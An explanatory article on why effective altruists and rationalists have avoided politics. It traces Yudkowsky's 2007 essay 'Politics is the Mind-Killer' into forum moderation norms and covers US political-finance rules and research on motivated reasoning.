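# Effective altruism's reluctance to engage in politics, and the idea that politics is the "mind-killer"

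## Who are the effective altruists, and what counts as politics here?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and who give to charities, choose careers and set up organisations accordingly. It took shape around 2010. Many of its members have long distrusted political action, and they often sum up this distrust with the phrase "Politics is the Mind-Killer", the title of a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 some of them, above all those who worry about AI, have turned to protests, lobbying and election spending, including in the US midterm elections of November 2026.

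In this dispute, "effective altruists" often refers to three communities that only partly overlap, and "politics" to anything from a technical memo to a party rally.

### Three overlapping communities

EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. People can join without applying, so nobody knows exactly who belongs. Respondents to the movement's own survey are mostly young (the median age in 2024 was 31), male (69%) and white (75%). About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

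The rationalist community consists of people who try to reason better and who gathered around the website LessWrong. The site grew out of an older blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote in the 2000s. Some early effective altruists first encountered effective altruism on LessWrong, but few LessWrong users came from effective altruism sites. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, only 5% of respondents had found it that way, while 22% had found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

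AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and the community of people who do it. Rationalists supplied many of its early ideas, and EA donors supplied much of its early money. About 15% of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in AI. Still, a safety researcher at a university or company may have no tie to rationalists or EA. AE Studio compared effective altruists with alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It surveyed the two groups separately, with about 375 participants in all.

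AI safety is one cause within EA, though from outside the two can look the same. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development has for many years received much more money. EA does have ties to the AI industry. Khaleej Times reported that many regard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a key figure of EA's early days, though he now keeps his distance from the movement. Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When people with such ties argue for AI laws, critics can ask whose interest they have in mind, a question that hardly arises when effective altruists promote malaria nets.

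### How members place themselves politically

The 2024 EA Survey, the latest with results on politics, had 2,078 respondents. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". For a rough comparison, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* poll of 3,288 US adult citizens, from the end of 2024, found that 26% called themselves far left, left or centre-left. The EA Survey is international and offers different options, but wording alone does not explain a gap that large.

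The 2024 respondents were somewhat less left-wing than those of 2022, with fewer choosing "left" and more choosing "centre-left". Because the number of respondents had also fallen by about 40%, one reader suspected that left-wing members had quit after the movement's scandals, the largest of which was the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent EA donor. The survey team checked this by tracking individuals across the two surveys. People on the left had dropped out of the sample at about the same rate (77%) as people on the centre-left (73%) and in the centre (74%). Of the 228 people who had called themselves left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 61 had moved to the centre-left, so at least part of the shift came from people changing their label.

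Another reader objected that "left" means different things in Scandinavia and the United States. The reply was that at least about 35% of respondents chose "left" in each of the countries with the most effective altruists, so the label is popular in all of them, though people may mean different things by it. Although effective altruists lean left, they don't simply adopt the left's causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which draws on the same 2024 survey, reports that over a third of respondents put climate change near the top and a similar share thought it should get little or no funding.

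The clearest political difference between LessWrong's readers and effective altruists is LessWrong's large libertarian minority. Its 2024 survey had 279 respondents. Of the 258 who gave a political label, 36.4% were liberal, 27.5% libertarian, 17.8% social democrat and 5.0% conservative. In the *2022 Survey Results*, which had 186 respondents, libertarians led liberals by 33.9% to 27.3%. The survey drew more than 3,000 people in 2016, but these later samples are small and self-selected, so the change in order may mean nothing. The libertarian share was large in both years.

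Conservatives are rare in both. When members describe their organisations as nonpartisan, they mean that the organisations have a rule against siding with a political party, though they may take sides on policies. The rule doesn't cover members' private votes, and we can't infer from a person's political leaning whether he or she wants the movement to act on it.

### How the movement chooses causes

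The largest funder of EA causes is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion.

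Coefficient Giving compares causes by three tests that are standard across EA:

- Scale (it writes "importance"): how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply.
- Neglectedness: how few resources the problem already receives.
- Tractability: how much further progress additional money or effort would bring.

Its worked example is lead poisoning. The problem is large in scale, causing around a million deaths a year, and was severely neglected. Before Coefficient Giving and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. As evidence of tractability, it cites Bangladesh, where researchers found high levels of lead in turmeric in 2019, the food safety authority took action, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

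Effective altruists often write the tests as ratios that multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The ratios stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra $1 million would have raised the old budget for lead by 7 to 10%, but it would raise a budget of $1 billion by only 0.1%. If the problems were equally large and tractable, the million would do far more good in the neglected field.

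Nothing in the formula excludes political work. In the Bangladeshi case, a state regulator did the decisive work. Coefficient Giving even attributes the need for philanthropy partly to political failure, because governments attend to their own voters, who do not include the foreign poor, would-be migrants or farmed animals.

### A ladder of political action

It helps to arrange political activity by how public and how partisan it is.

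**Policy work** is research, drafting and advice for officials, without appealing to the public or voters. An engineer who explains to a ministry how to test paint for lead is doing policy work.

**Lobbying** means asking lawmakers or their staff to support or oppose a particular measure. The engineer now wants a certain vote, and says so.

**Public campaigning** brings in outsiders through protests, petitions and advertising, so that officials feel pressure from people other than experts.

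**Electoral giving** means donating to candidates, or to groups that support or oppose them. It also includes volunteering for a candidate.

**Open support for a party** commits a person or an organisation to one side across the whole range of issues.

A reasonable person can stop at any of these steps, for different reasons at each. An adviser may refuse to lobby because officials trust her not to push an agenda. A lobbyist who talks to both parties may avoid a public campaign because publicity can cause polarisation, in which opinion on an issue comes to follow party loyalty. Someone who organises protests may still refuse to fund candidates, because a candidate also has positions on many other subjects and the defeated opponent may hold the donation against them. And a donor may support two Republicans and two Democrats who agree on one bill, which a loyal member of either party would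 have little reason to do.

The order is not strict. Some people would quietly donate to a candidate but never join a protest, while some protesters consider private lobbying more compromising than protesting.

EA took up the milder forms of political work early. In the 2024 survey, 12.8% of highly engaged respondents named government and policy as their main career strategy, against 7.2% of the less engaged. Coefficient Giving says it was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement for more house building, and credits its grantees with leading the way to new housing laws in New York and California. It also funds campaigns that put public pressure on companies to treat farmed animals better. These accounts of success come from the funder itself, but it clearly pays for political work.

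Much of the quarrel over EA and politics arises because people use the word "politics" for every rung of the ladder. One member says that the movement should stay out of politics, meaning that it should not endorse Democrats. Another hears a ban on advising governments and answers with the turmeric example. The two may not disagree about anything. People add to the confusion by also using "politics" to mean a subject of conversation. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about this kind of talk, such as arguing about parties on an internet forum, which is not on the ladder.

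### The American legal forms

Most of the recent campaigning has taken place in the United States, where the law sets different rules for different levels of political activity. Two of the labels come from the paragraphs of the tax code that exempt nonprofits from tax.

A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may publish policy research and do a limited amount of lobbying, but it may not support or oppose any candidate for office. Many EA organisations take this form, so their silence at election time is a legal duty and only weak evidence of what their staff think of politics.

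A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby without limit for its purposes, and it may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. Gifts to it are not tax-deductible. It usually does not have to publish its donors' names, hence the phrase "dark money".

A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors (Political Law Briefing, 2025).

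Hard money is money that donors give directly to a candidate's campaign, and the law caps it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the rules. Under the limits in its *Contribution limits for 2025-2026 federal elections*, an individual could give $3,500 per election to a candidate, $5,000 a year to a traditional PAC and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the primary and the general election count separately, so one person could give one candidate $7,000 over the cycle that ended on 3 November 2026. The FEC adjusts the candidate limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, next in 2027. In 2014, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on the total that one person may give to all candidates together.

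| Recipient | May it back candidates? | Limit on one person's gift, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | No | None |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Yes, but not as its main activity | None |
| Super PAC | Yes, without coordinating with them | None |
| Candidate's campaign | It is the candidate's own | $3,500 per election |

A hundred donors who each give a candidate the maximum contribute $700,000 in total. One rich person can give that much to a super PAC, but a super PAC has to work out from outside the campaign what would help, whereas a campaign decides how to spend the money it receives directly, known as hard money. Because no donor can exceed the cap, a candidate who wants hard money needs many people who are each willing to give thousands of dollars. EA has unusually many such people. In the 2024 survey, 15% of respondents said their main career strategy was "earning to give",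 which means earning money in order to donate it.

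## What does "Politics is the Mind-Killer" say, and how did its title become a norm?

Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. The title adapts a line from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, "Fear is the mind-killer". The essay is short and consists mostly of advice for people who write about science and rationality. More than 200 later posts and comments, some from 2026, link to it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Many people who used the title as a slogan meant a broader rule than the one Yudkowsky proposed.

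### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky begins by writing that politics was a matter of life and death in the environment where humans evolved, and that it also affected a person's wealth, allies, reputation and chances of finding a mate. Losing an argument could get people killed, and winning one could let them kill a rival. People still have the reactions that suited those stakes, so they can respond to a discussion of the minimum wage as if their survival depended on it.

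Yudkowsky cites no research for this and calls the reasons obvious. In the comments, one reader asked for papers, experiments or mathematical models, and offered the rival explanation that humans benefit from joining a group and sticking to it, whether it is a sports team, a school class or a party. Another reader mentioned the wars of the Greek city-states, and others replied that cities and farming came much too late to count as the ancestral environment. Nobody produced a test that could decide between the two explanations. Most of his advice doesn't depend on either one, since a writer only has to notice that readers get angry about politics. Psychologists' experiments on political reasoning are more directly relevant.

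Yudkowsky's best-known image is that "Arguments are soldiers". He thinks that once people in a political dispute know which side they are on, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument for the other side, because a concession feels like treason. Suppose that a supporter of a higher minimum wage reads a study that favours her view but has a serious flaw. The study deserves little weight as evidence, but if she tells her allies so, they may wonder whether she has changed sides. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Yudkowsky adds that other members of the group punish a person who judges the evidence fairly.

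Yudkowsky advises writers who want to make a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics if they can. If the point is itself political, they can use an old quarrel, such as the fate of Louis XVI in the French Revolution. If the topic really is a current dispute, they should discuss it without insulting a whole party. For example, they can write about the attempt to ban evolution from school curricula, but they should not blame the entire Republican Party, because some readers may be Republicans who think that a few rogues are at fault. He compares the partisan jab to a chocolate cookie, which is pleasant but not necessarily good for you.

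### The Nixon diamond

Yudkowsky's main example comes from research on nonmonotonic reasoning, a branch of AI. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when we add another premise. But in everyday reasoning, if we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety can fly, and we take the conclusion back if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin. AI researchers wanted programs that could handle rules like "birds can fly," which normally hold but have exceptions.

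The puzzle known as the Nixon diamond shows what happens when two such rules collide:

- Quakers are normally pacifists.
- Republicans are normally not pacifists.
- Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican.

The Quaker rule implies that Nixon is a pacifist, and the Republican rule implies that he isn't. Neither rule is more specific than the other in the way that "penguins don't fly" is more specific than "birds fly", so the puzzle gives the program no basis for preferring one. A "credulous" program picks one of the two consistent answers, while a "sceptical" program draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism.

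A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky states the rules with "all" where the usual version has "normally". This turns the puzzle into a contradiction, because if all Quakers are pacifists and no Republicans are, nobody can be both a Quaker and a Republican, as Nixon was. But the slip doesn't affect Yudkowsky's complaint, which is about using a politician as the example.

The puzzle doesn't depend on political parties. We get the same one if people who live by the canal normally cycle to work, people who work nights normally drive, and Ana lives by the canal and works nights. The Nixon version can distract students from the logic by making them think about, say, the Vietnam War, and Yudkowsky worries that it may also make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suspects that whoever chose the example couldn't resist a dig at the other side.

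That suspicion is only a guess about someone's motive, and LessWrong members disputed it in *SEQ RERUN: Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2011), a thread for rereading the essay. One participant pointed out that during the war, Nixon's opponents had accused him of hypocrisy because he came from a Quaker family. Another doubted that many Republicans would take offence, because few still defended Nixon after Watergate. A third answer was that the example distracts readers whether or not it insults them. This is the best defence of Yudkowsky's advice, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and a distracting example is a poor choice when another would teach the same lesson.

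### What the essay leaves open

Yudkowsky calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", but he thinks it is a terrible subject for *learning* or *discussing* rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. Near the end of the 2007 version, he wrote that he did not think the blog Overcoming Bias should be apolitical. The edited version now on LessWrong replaces the blog's name with "we", which makes the sentence sound like a statement about a whole community.

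Yudkowsky gives no advice here on voting, donating, lobbying or running for office, and a parliamentary candidate could agree with everything he says. To derive a rule against political action from the essay, we'd need at least two more premises: that people who act in politics reason as badly as people who quarrel about it online, and that the damage to their judgement outweighs whatever they achieve. He defends neither, and years later he campaigned publicly for limits on AI.

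Still, the essay gave readers some grounds for keeping politics off a rationality website. Yudkowsky's condition for discussing rationality through politics is that all the participants are already rational, and no public forum can guarantee that. The word "individually" also suggests that he trusted private thought about politics more than group discussion of it. But the essay does not support extending the restriction from a forum's conversation to everything its members do elsewhere.

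### Two companion pieces

Yudkowsky had written about political loyalty two months earlier, in *A Fable of Science and Politics*. It begins with the historical Blues and Greens, rival chariot-racing fans who murdered each other in the streets of the Roman Empire. Yudkowsky then imagines a society that has lived underground so long that nobody remembers the sky. Old writings call the sky "cerulean", which some people take to mean blue and others green. People's belief about the colour now marks which faction they belong to, as do other beliefs that have no logical connection to it. Blues favour taxes on income and stricter marriage laws, while Greens favour taxes on sales and easier divorce. They also disagree about whether the Earth is round.

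Yudkowsky tells the story six times, each time with a different traveller who finds a passage to the surface and sees that the sky is blue. Aditya, a Blue, is triumphant and decides that the truce with the Greens is over. Barron, a Green, weeps because he feels the universe has sided with the enemy. Charles, a Blue professor who has always taught that both views deserve respect, fears what the news will do and plans to block the passage. Daria, a Green, forces herself to accept the truth and concludes that she must now become a Blue, as though the colour of the sky settled the tax question too. Eddin laughs bitterly at all the blood shed over nothing. Ferris simply notes the sky's colour and goes off to explore.

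The reader is plainly meant to admire Ferris, and the moral, that a fact is a fact whichever side it helps, fits the essay. But Ferris's curiosity does nothing to keep the peace underground. One commenter predicted that Aditya would kill Ferris as soon as they met, and would cautiously welcome Daria as an ally. Another said that once he settles a disputed question to his own satisfaction, he usually moves on to new ones, and that such disputes may drag on because those who learn the answer leave the conversation. Charles does protect the peace, by making sure that nobody hears about the sky, but Yudkowsky does not present this as wisdom. A forum that bans a subject to avoid a quarrel behaves more like Charles than like Ferris.

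In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, published thirteen days after the mind-killer essay, Yudkowsky distinguishes questions of fact from questions of policy. On a question of fact, the strong evidence should favor one side. An observation is strong evidence for a hypothesis if it is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If life on Earth arose by natural selection, we should not expect to find equally strong evidence that it did not.

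A policy, by contrast, has many consequences, and there is no reason to expect them all to be good or all bad. His example is a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to allow shops that sell banned products. Yudkowsky replied that some poor and badly educated mother of five would buy a drink containing sulphuric acid for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a prediction that supporters and opponents of the shops should both accept, but people took it as an argument for regulation. A supporter can say that the woman will die, that she did not deserve it, and that the shops should open anyway because the benefits are larger. But supporters are tempted to deny the harm by claiming that nobody will be hurt or that those who are hurt deserve it.

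Yudkowsky repeats the slogan here and traces the one-sidedness to people treating arguments as soldiers. He argues that if supporters of a policy see its every drawback as an enemy soldier, they will come to believe that it has no drawbacks. He also warns against always splitting the difference between two popular positions, since one policy may be much better than the other. The piece discusses a live political question, the regulation of dangerous products, within two weeks of his advice to avoid contemporary political examples. His rule plainly allowed this, since he could hardly have made his point about policy without such an example.

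### From advice to custom

When LessWrong opened in 2009, its introductory page linked to the essay. The norm that developed there was stricter than the essay. Yudkowsky had objected to partisan digs, but members complained that others downvoted any comment that even resembled a current policy dispute. Some thought the downvoting made matters worse because people who lost points for mentioning a policy felt attacked and hit back.

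The site's own summaries encouraged the broad reading. LessWrong's *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, a wiki page about the essay and its companions, quotes the evolutionary claim and then the passage about soldiers. An ellipsis replaces the paragraph between them, in which Yudkowsky calls politics an important domain. Someone who read only this summary would learn that politics damages the mind, but not that Yudkowsky wanted people to think about politics.

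The phrase also spread beyond LessWrong. In April 2012 a commenter on the economics blog Econlib (2012) posted only LessWrong's name and the slogan in a thread about partisanship. A LessWrong post, *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, reported that the columnist Gene Healy had quoted Yudkowsky to support the view that "Politics makes us worse". Healy was using the line to argue against politics in general, although Yudkowsky's essay was about how to choose examples for a lesson.

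Even the people who ran LessWrong are unsure whether it ever formally banned political discussion. One member remembered "basically just a ban" during the 2016 US election, while another recalled people voluntarily following an implicit norm and found some election talk in the archives. The rules became clearer when the site relaunched in 2017. *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* listed "hot-button political issues" among the things to keep off the front page, along with topics of fleeting importance such as a politician's recent actions. Members could still write about politics on their personal blogs within the site.

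In January 2020, with a US presidential election approaching, the moderators published *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*. They said they might hide election posts from the home page and the lists of recent discussion. They repeated the slogan and admitted that it had become "a norm a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". Yudkowsky had worried mostly about how political examples affect readers. The moderators repeated that concern, but they also worried about who would join the site and who would leave.

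They described the process roughly as follows. A forum starts with people who care only about rationality. Others join who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics, and at first they talk about rationality like everyone else. Then they start to discuss politics with one another, which attracts people who care 60% about rationality and 40% about politics. Politics may be easier or more rewarding to talk about, so its share of the discussion keeps growing. Members who dislike politics, or fear for their reputation, drop out. A forum can lose its purpose through this change in membership even if nobody reasons badly.

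The mechanism is plausible, but the notice gave no example of it happening on LessWrong. A commenter who searched for earlier election quarrels found little, and another remembered only the occasional person posting about politics, not a swarm. A moderator replied that the site had not had personal blogs during the previous election, so members now had a new place to argue. The rule was therefore a precaution. The scarcity of earlier quarrels may mean either that the danger was small or that the earlier custom had worked.

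Readers also disagreed about how much the notice should cover. One thought the site should drop even abstract discussions whose best examples were political, because readers would think of those examples anyway. A moderator defended using invented examples. To discuss how factions divide over facts as well as values, a writer can imagine one party that thinks vanilla causes cancer and another that doesn't. The conversation then stays on factions instead of becoming a fight over which real party is right.

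### The EA Forum's policy of 2020

The EA Forum adopted a written policy in the same election year. In *Politics on the EA Forum*, Aaron Gertler, then one of the Forum's moderators, explained that political questions plainly matter for improving the world, but that partisan discussion tends to polarise public forums, uses up a community's attention and leads to emotional arguments. He presented this as a lesson from experience, without relying on Yudkowsky or evolution.

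The policy allows political posts but limits where some of them appear. "Frontpage" posts appear on the home page, while "Personal Blog" posts appear only in the full list of posts, on the author's profile or on topic pages. Posts for or against a candidate go into Personal Blog. Posts that neutrally ask for opinions on a candidate go there too, since the replies would amount to advocacy, as do posts on policies with little connection to the movement's main causes, such as gun rights. A general method for scoring any candidate or a campaign for more Canadian development aid may appear on the Frontpage. The moderators can make exceptions, for instance if a party that wanted to destroy civilisation were leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

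The distinction is therefore between parties and policies, and a good deal of political work remains visible. This can produce odd results. A proposal to increase foreign aid may appear on the home page, but a post arguing that one candidate would abolish foreign aid may not, even if more money depends on the election than on the proposal.

Readers were sometimes stricter than the rule. In 2020 a member posted recommendations for helping Democrats in the election. Within twelve hours other members had downvoted the post almost to zero, and its author removed it without any moderator stepping in. The incident is better evidence of the mood at the time than the policy is, because votes show what ordinary members were willing to see.

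### A second title for the same essay

In January 2021 a LessWrong moderator known as Raemon tried to repair the damage he thought the slogan had done. He reprinted almost the whole essay as *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a title that names one of its actual recommendations. He had earlier argued that a large group can coordinate on only about five words of any message, an idea prompted partly by the mind-killer essay. Some people never read the essay, others forgot the details, and they passed on the title to friends. Some heard it as "politics == boo", and LessWrong ended up with a vague norm against politics. Raemon did not say whether this norm was good or bad. He thought that members might have been right to protect a rationality site from politics, but also that politics was sometimes important.

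A commenter added a less flattering explanation of the slogan's success. When a newcomer wants to discuss politics but clearly lacks the skill, saying "politics is the mind-killer" is more polite than saying "you are not rational enough for this", because it blames the subject rather than the person. The commenter suspected that this politeness made members pay less attention to differences in skill and made the site worse at keeping out people who lacked it. If this is right, part of the norm's appeal had nothing to do with the dangers of politics, and the norm also restricted able people, though members had aimed it at others.

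The same thread shows that the moderators made an exception during the COVID-19 pandemic. They put blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly updates on the front page, although they acknowledged that the posts violated their guidelines. The updates contained useful information on the virus, but they also called for abolishing the World Health Organization and described New York's mayor as the second-worst person. One member objected that rules are hardly rules if favoured writers are exempt, and would have preferred calmer posts on the pandemic from a wider range of people. The moderators answered that many readers lacked good information in an emergency, that the posts were valuable, and that Mowshowitz had already toned them down. One moderator shared the objector's unease and wanted a system that relied less on judgement. Evidently the moderators were willing to set the norm aside once they thought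 the stakes were high enough. Effective altruists who worry about AI could make the same argument for discussing AI politics.

### The rules in 2026

LessWrong's current norms date from later in 2021. In *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*, Raemon (2021) told members to read a set of posts before discussing politics and to be extra careful and charitable when they do. He recommended that people who join to weigh in on a current controversy start with other topics. Moderators do not promote news-driven posts to the front page, so that mostly long-standing readers see them. The post's wording was unchanged in September 2026.

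The EA Forum has also kept its approach. In July 2026, *Politics on the EA Forum* still assigned posts about particular candidates to Personal Blog and said there was no general ban on political content.

Members had criticised the Forum's rule in the meantime. In *Politics and the EA Forum* (2024), posted around the time of that year's US presidential election, a member argued that the result would affect most of the movement's causes more than any other event that year. The member asked whether effective altruists shouldn't be able to discuss it rationally, if any community could. JP Addison, a moderator, replied on election day by quoting the policy. Another member objected that the Forum had hosted bitter arguments about scandals within the movement, which were no easier to discuss calmly, and wanted to leave the sorting to readers' votes. *Politics and the EA Forum* also contains a reply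 to this objection, which argues that moderators can recognise inflammatory subjects well enough and that the question is which subjects the policy should cover.

In 2026, both sites allow members to discuss politics but make such discussion harder to find. This can matter a good deal, because a newcomer who sees only the home page will see very little argument about elections and may conclude that the community has no interest in it. The rules apply only to posts, so a member can knock on doors for a candidate without breaking them.

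### Objections from inside the community

An early LessWrong criticism of the slogan, "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer" (January 2012), argued that the norm had drifted away from the essay. It argued that Yudkowsky had wanted people to keep politics out of discussions about other things, and that members should not vote down a post about politics just for being political if it had something to do with rationality.

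A norm can be useful even if it rests on a misreading. Members argued more than once that the community did not have to treat Yudkowsky's word as final and could restrict political talk for its own reasons. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that people who defend the wider norm need to give those reasons, as the moderators did in 2020, and can't settle the matter by quoting the title.

Rob Bensinger, a writer who has worked with Yudkowsky, accepted the warning but disliked the wording. In "Politics is hard mode" (July 2014), he proposed "hard mode" instead, a video-game term for a more difficult setting. Difficulty comes in degrees and varies from person to person, and people can prepare for politics by practising on easier questions first. "Mind-killer" suggests that everyone who touches the subject is lost, and telling opponents they are "mind-killed" is an insult that will hardly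 help them think.

One critic doubted that a new phrase would change much, because members disagreed about what counted as political. Some treated claims about race and genetics as ordinary science, while others saw them as political advocacy. Another member had always taken the slogan to be about loyalty to a party or nation, and thought the site discussed political principles all the time, usually politely. On that reading, the norm was much narrower than its critics feared. But a norm that people understand so differently is hard to follow, and cautious members will tend to obey the strictest version.

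By March 2019 the complaint had become a question, "Has 'politics is the mind-killer' been a mind-killer?" A phrase that people repeat to end a discussion can stop thought, as a party slogan can. One member argued that anything with high stakes, anything that involves the outside world, and even large-scale cooperation among friends will lead people to attack one another's judgement, so a group that avoids whatever gets "too political" has committed itself to having no impact. Others answered, as people had in 2012, that the essay had warned only against *unnecessary* politics. That defends Yudkowsky's essay, but not a community that had adopted the broader rule.

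Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, linked to Yudkowsky's essay in a June 2021 post whose title called power dynamics "a blind spot or blurry spot" in the community's picture of the world, "especially around AI". This objection is serious for people who expect AI to change who holds power. They can hardly predict what companies and governments will do with such systems if they have trained themselves not to look at how companies and governments compete. Other LessWrong members had made the related point that an AI meant to act on humanity's wishes needs some rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's, and that this is very close to choosing a voting system.

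One member, however, wanted LessWrong to remain a place to discuss AI risk without becoming associated with other people's politics. An outsider who sees inflammatory posts about race or elections on a site may dismiss the technical work next to them. Someone who found this persuasive replied that the problem would return anyway, because risks to all of humanity are inherently political and the movement was growing. The two concerns are compatible, because a forum can study power, institutions and laws in depth while keeping out arguments over which candidate to support. Both sites make roughly this distinction, but the four-word slogan does not express it. The complaint was still being made in August 2025, when an EA Forum post titled "Politics is an EA blindspot" linked to the essay.

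### How much did the essay cause?

The essay's influence on LessWrong's rules is well documented, since the moderators used its title in their 2020 notice and Raemon traced the vague norm to it. There is little evidence that it influenced how members voted, used their money or chose their careers.

The evidence is mostly testimony. Under the 2020 notice, a commenter wrote that he was "already pretty uninterested in politics" and that LessWrong had reinforced his disinterest. Another member regretted not having learned about politics earlier, which suggests that avoiding it had drawbacks, though not that the essay was to blame.

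Yudkowsky's essay seems to have put into words a preference that his audience already had, so many of these people might well have avoided politics anyway. Bloggers were already discussing the idea. Nine days before the essay, a small blog post entitled *On "political irrationality"* (2007) discussed a paper called *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, which another blogger had recommended. And when Yudkowsky published his essay on Overcoming Bias, readers agreed at once that contemporary politics should rarely appear there.

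Some of them also had a different reason for it, which was that taking part in politics seemed futile. One early commenter called politics unimportant because most people's opinions have practically no effect on the world, and compared trying to be right about it to doing Sudoku. In the 2012 thread on Econlib, a commenter wrote that the chance of changing an election was small enough to ignore. This argument would hold even if politics did no harm to anyone's judgement. LessWrong's many libertarians may have had a further reason, since people who expect little good from government have less cause to take part in it. Effective altruists also had their three tests, which can count against a crowded field such as a presidential election.

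To separate the essay's effect from the kind of people it attracted, we'd need to know what the same people would have done without it. The simplest approach is to count how often the same regular writers on Overcoming Bias mentioned current parties and politicians in the months before and after 18 February 2007. A sudden drop would suggest that the essay had an effect, while a steady low level would suggest that they had never been interested. The count would cover their writing but not their actions.

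A comparison within effective altruism would come closer to answering the question. Some members arrived through LessWrong and others through global-health charities, and many of the second group may never have read Yudkowsky. If the LessWrong group donated to candidates less often than people of the same age, country, income and political leaning who came by another route, the slogan would be one possible cause. Another would be temperament, which may differ between people who enjoy LessWrong and people who don't. It would help to record new members' political activity before and after they first read the essay.

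An experiment could remove that doubt. Researchers could randomly assign people who have never heard of Yudkowsky to read the full essay, the slogan alone, Bensinger's "hard mode" version or something unrelated, and then offer them a chance to volunteer or donate in an election. If the slogan reduced participation and the full essay did not, this would support Raemon's view that the title was the problem. However, the experiment would measure only the effect of a single reading, not the effect of years in a community where friends repeat the phrase and members downvote posts that ignore it.

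Without such evidence, the most defensible view is that the essay gave a name and a respectable justification to a reluctance many readers already felt, and that the name made the reluctance easier to enforce on others. The essay probably changed what people posted more than what they did elsewhere, because forum members could punish a post but not a vote or a donation.

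## Does politics make people reason worse?

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people in a political dispute defend their side instead of weighing the evidence, as Yudkowsky claimed. People who repeat his slogan often run together three different claims:

- Political topics distort judgement, because people read evidence less accurately when it touches on a party dispute.
- Arguing for a side distorts judgement further, because people come to believe what they have to defend.
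- Campaigning corrupts an organisation's thinking, so that a group that takes up advocacy becomes worse at finding out what is true.

A person can accept that party loyalty affects how voters read a table of figures and still doubt that a research institute will lose its judgement once it hires a lobbyist.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment on political topics comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. In 2013 they showed 1,111 US adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results meant. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others read about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same for both topics. They also appear in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, and in one version of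 the skin-cream problem they look like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the last column. The right method is to compare the share of people who got better in each group, which was 75% of those who used the cream and 84% of those who didn't, so the users did worse. The researchers chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer, that the cream works. Some people compare 223 with 75 and notice that most users got better, but this ignores what happened to people who went without the cream. Others compare 223 with 107, but this ignores that more than twice as many people used the cream as did not.

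For the gun-control version, they changed the headings to "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime". With the headings in that order, cities with a ban did worse than cities without one, as an American conservative would expect and welcome. Other participants saw the same numbers with the headings swapped, so that the ban had reduced crime, as a liberal would hope.

Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers also measured each person's numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to work with numbers. In the skin cream version, numeracy helped people of every political outlook, and 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, compared with only 57% in the gun ban version.

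On the gun problem, highly numerate partisans were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it favoured their own side than when it favoured the other. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. The skin-cream problem showed no meaningful gap between the parties.

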